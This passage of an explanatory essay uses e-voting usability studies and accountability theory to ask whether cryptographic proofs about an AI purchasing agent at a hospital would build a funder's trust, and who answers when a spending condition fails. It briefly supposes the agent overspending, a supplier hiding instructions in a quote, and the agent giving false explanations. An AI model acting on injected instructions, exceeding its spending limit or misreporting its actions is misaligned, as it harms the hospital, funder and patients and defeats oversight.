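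Acemyan and colleagues think better design can probably prevent these errors. McBurnett, Carback and colleagues (2015), in *Scantegrity Responds to Rice Study on Usability*, criticised the analysis of Scantegrity II, a system some of them had designed. Acemyan, Kortum and colleagues (2022) later described another system, STAR-Vote, as "empirically proven to be easy to use" in the full title of *Summative Usability Assessments of STAR-Vote*. The low success rates therefore don't seem to be an unavoidable result of using cryptography.

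Understanding is a separate problem. For *Intelligo ut Confido*, Zollinger, Rønne and colleagues (2024) recruited 300 people in the UK to try Selene, a system in which voters use a tracking number to find their vote in the published results. Voters can also show a fake number to anyone who tries to buy their vote. Participants could watch a four-minute video before they worked through a tutorial and answered eight questions about their trust in the system. They then played a game in which a buyer offered them 70 pence to vote against their own opinion. Zollinger and colleagues counted participants as understanding Selene if they voted as they wished and gave the buyer a fake number.

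Participants reported low trust on average, but those who understood the system trusted it more. This doesn't show that better explanations would raise trust, because people who already trusted the system may have paid more attention. Everyone used the same application, so the study can't show whether trust would have fallen if the system had miscounted votes. In an early pilot, none of the five participants watched the video.

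These studies are about ballots, so they only suggest how people would react to a proof about an AI agent. But they give reason to doubt that a sound proof would make the finance officer trust the hospital more. *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (2016) notes that matching an encrypted receipt to a public list didn't reassure voters, and that people often stop checking once they're used to a system. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) points out that statistical audits move the difficult work from voters to auditors. The funder could similarly let software check the proofs, pay a specialist to examine that software, and show the finance officer each condition in plain language next to the result.

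### Who answers for a failed condition

Suppose the hospital can't prove condition (a) the following month, and an expert confirms that its software is working. The funder can conclude that the agent overspent, but the missing proof doesn't show why. A staff member may have typed €80,000 into the agent's settings instead of €50,000, or a supplier may have hidden instructions in a quote. The model's provider may have changed the model overnight. Or a doctor may have ordered a ventilator for a patient who would otherwise have died, in which case many people would say the hospital did the right thing.

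In Real Life's *Odd Numbers*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale cites Edward Rubin's definition of accountability as the ability to demand an explanation from someone and to reward or punish them for it or for their performance. If the grant requires the hospital to repay any excess whatever the cause, the funder can impose that penalty without an explanation, knowing only that the condition failed. But to decide who was at fault, or how to stop it from happening again, the funder needs to know why it failed. The hospital could prove further facts about its committed log, such as that someone changed the spending limit on the 14th, but it would have to disclose part of the record to say who changed it.

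The agent can't take the hospital's place, because any explanation it produces may be false and the funder can't usefully punish it. Pasquale also asks who the people running such systems should be accountable to, and criticises companies that treat this as a technical matter for engineers. If the agent opens a patient's file, the hospital may owe the funder money under the grant agreement. The patient never signed that agreement, but also has a claim to know who read the file and why.

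A valid proof can even make it easier to avoid answering questions. If someone asks the purchasing manager about the twelve payments of €990, she can truthfully reply that all three conditions held. Before the agent makes its first payment, the grant should therefore name a person at the hospital who must answer such questions and show the relevant log entries.
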